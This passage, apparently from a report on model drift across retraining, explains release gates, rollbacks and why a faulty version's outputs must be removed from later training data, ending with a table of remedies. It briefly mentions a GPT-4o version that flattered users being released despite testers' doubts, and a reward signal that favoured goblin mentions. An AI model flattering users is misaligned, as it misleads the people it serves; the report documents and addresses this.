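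The three studies of seeded iterated learning and multitask training, from 2020 and 2021, all used simulated partners and models much smaller than current assistants. Their results are best treated as ideas to test, not as estimates of what the methods would achieve today.

### Block a release that has drifted

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before users receive it. Cursor uses one for every update to Composer. Meta's tests include human comparisons, standard benchmarks and measures of style, such as how often replies match known templates. Nie and colleagues also require new models to pass automated safety tests and a review by people who try to make them misbehave.

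The gate also has to compare each version with the frozen reference version to catch a slow decline. If each update loses 2% of the remaining landmarks and the museum's limit is a 5% loss, the gate blocks the third update, when the total loss reaches 5.9%.

Frequent releases make false alarms a practical problem. A company that releases a version every five hours runs the gate about 34 times a week. If a measure has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will wrongly block one or two versions a week. The company can repeat the test with more outputs, which takes time, or set a looser limit and miss smaller changes.

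A gate can also fail because nobody acts on its warning, as when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results will block a release.

### Why restoring the old version may not be enough

A developer that keeps the previous version ready can limit the damage quickly by rolling back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a rollback changes only the model that users see. The faulty version's outputs may still be in the data used to train the next one.

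Suppose the museum has 20,000 recorded directions, and 2% of them end with "You can't miss it!" A faulty version then writes another 15,000, of which 30% end with the phrase. The engineers restore the old version, and the share of new directions ending with the phrase falls back to 2%. But if they later train on all 35,000 records, 14% of the training examples will end with the phrase, up from the original 2%.

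The engineers can avoid this by storing the version number with every output and leaving out the faulty version's outputs. They also need to check the conversations used as prompts, any reward model trained on the faulty outputs, and models already in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins.

Before the next run, the developer should therefore find out which data and rewards contributed to the fault. OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins by checking which reward signals favoured outputs containing them, and by tracking how often they appeared during training with and without the instruction to be nerdy.

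Cleaning the data takes some judgement, because a filter that removed every mention of an animal would also remove useful text. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that had become verbal habits, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Which remedies have faced real users

| Remedy | Longest relevant test | Evidence about its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from users' own sentences | Four rounds of the picture game | Compared with versions without it, though these also had less training data |
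| Checking candidate outputs as a listener | Four rounds of the picture game | Compared with versions without it |
| Continuing from the latest model | Seven rounds of the card game | Compared with restarting |
| Filtering repeated phrases | Live use at Meta | A fall in repeated phrases, but no separate results for sample answers and prompts |
| KL penalty and older training data | Live use at Meta | No reported comparison without them |
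| Release gates | Live use at Meta and Cursor | No reported comparison without them |
| Fixed human-written share | Simulated retraining over 13 rounds | Theory and simulation, without users |
| Seeded iterated learning and its supervised variant | Translation game between programs | Compared with other methods, without users |
| Multitask training against drift | Strategy game between programs | Compared with single-task training, without users |
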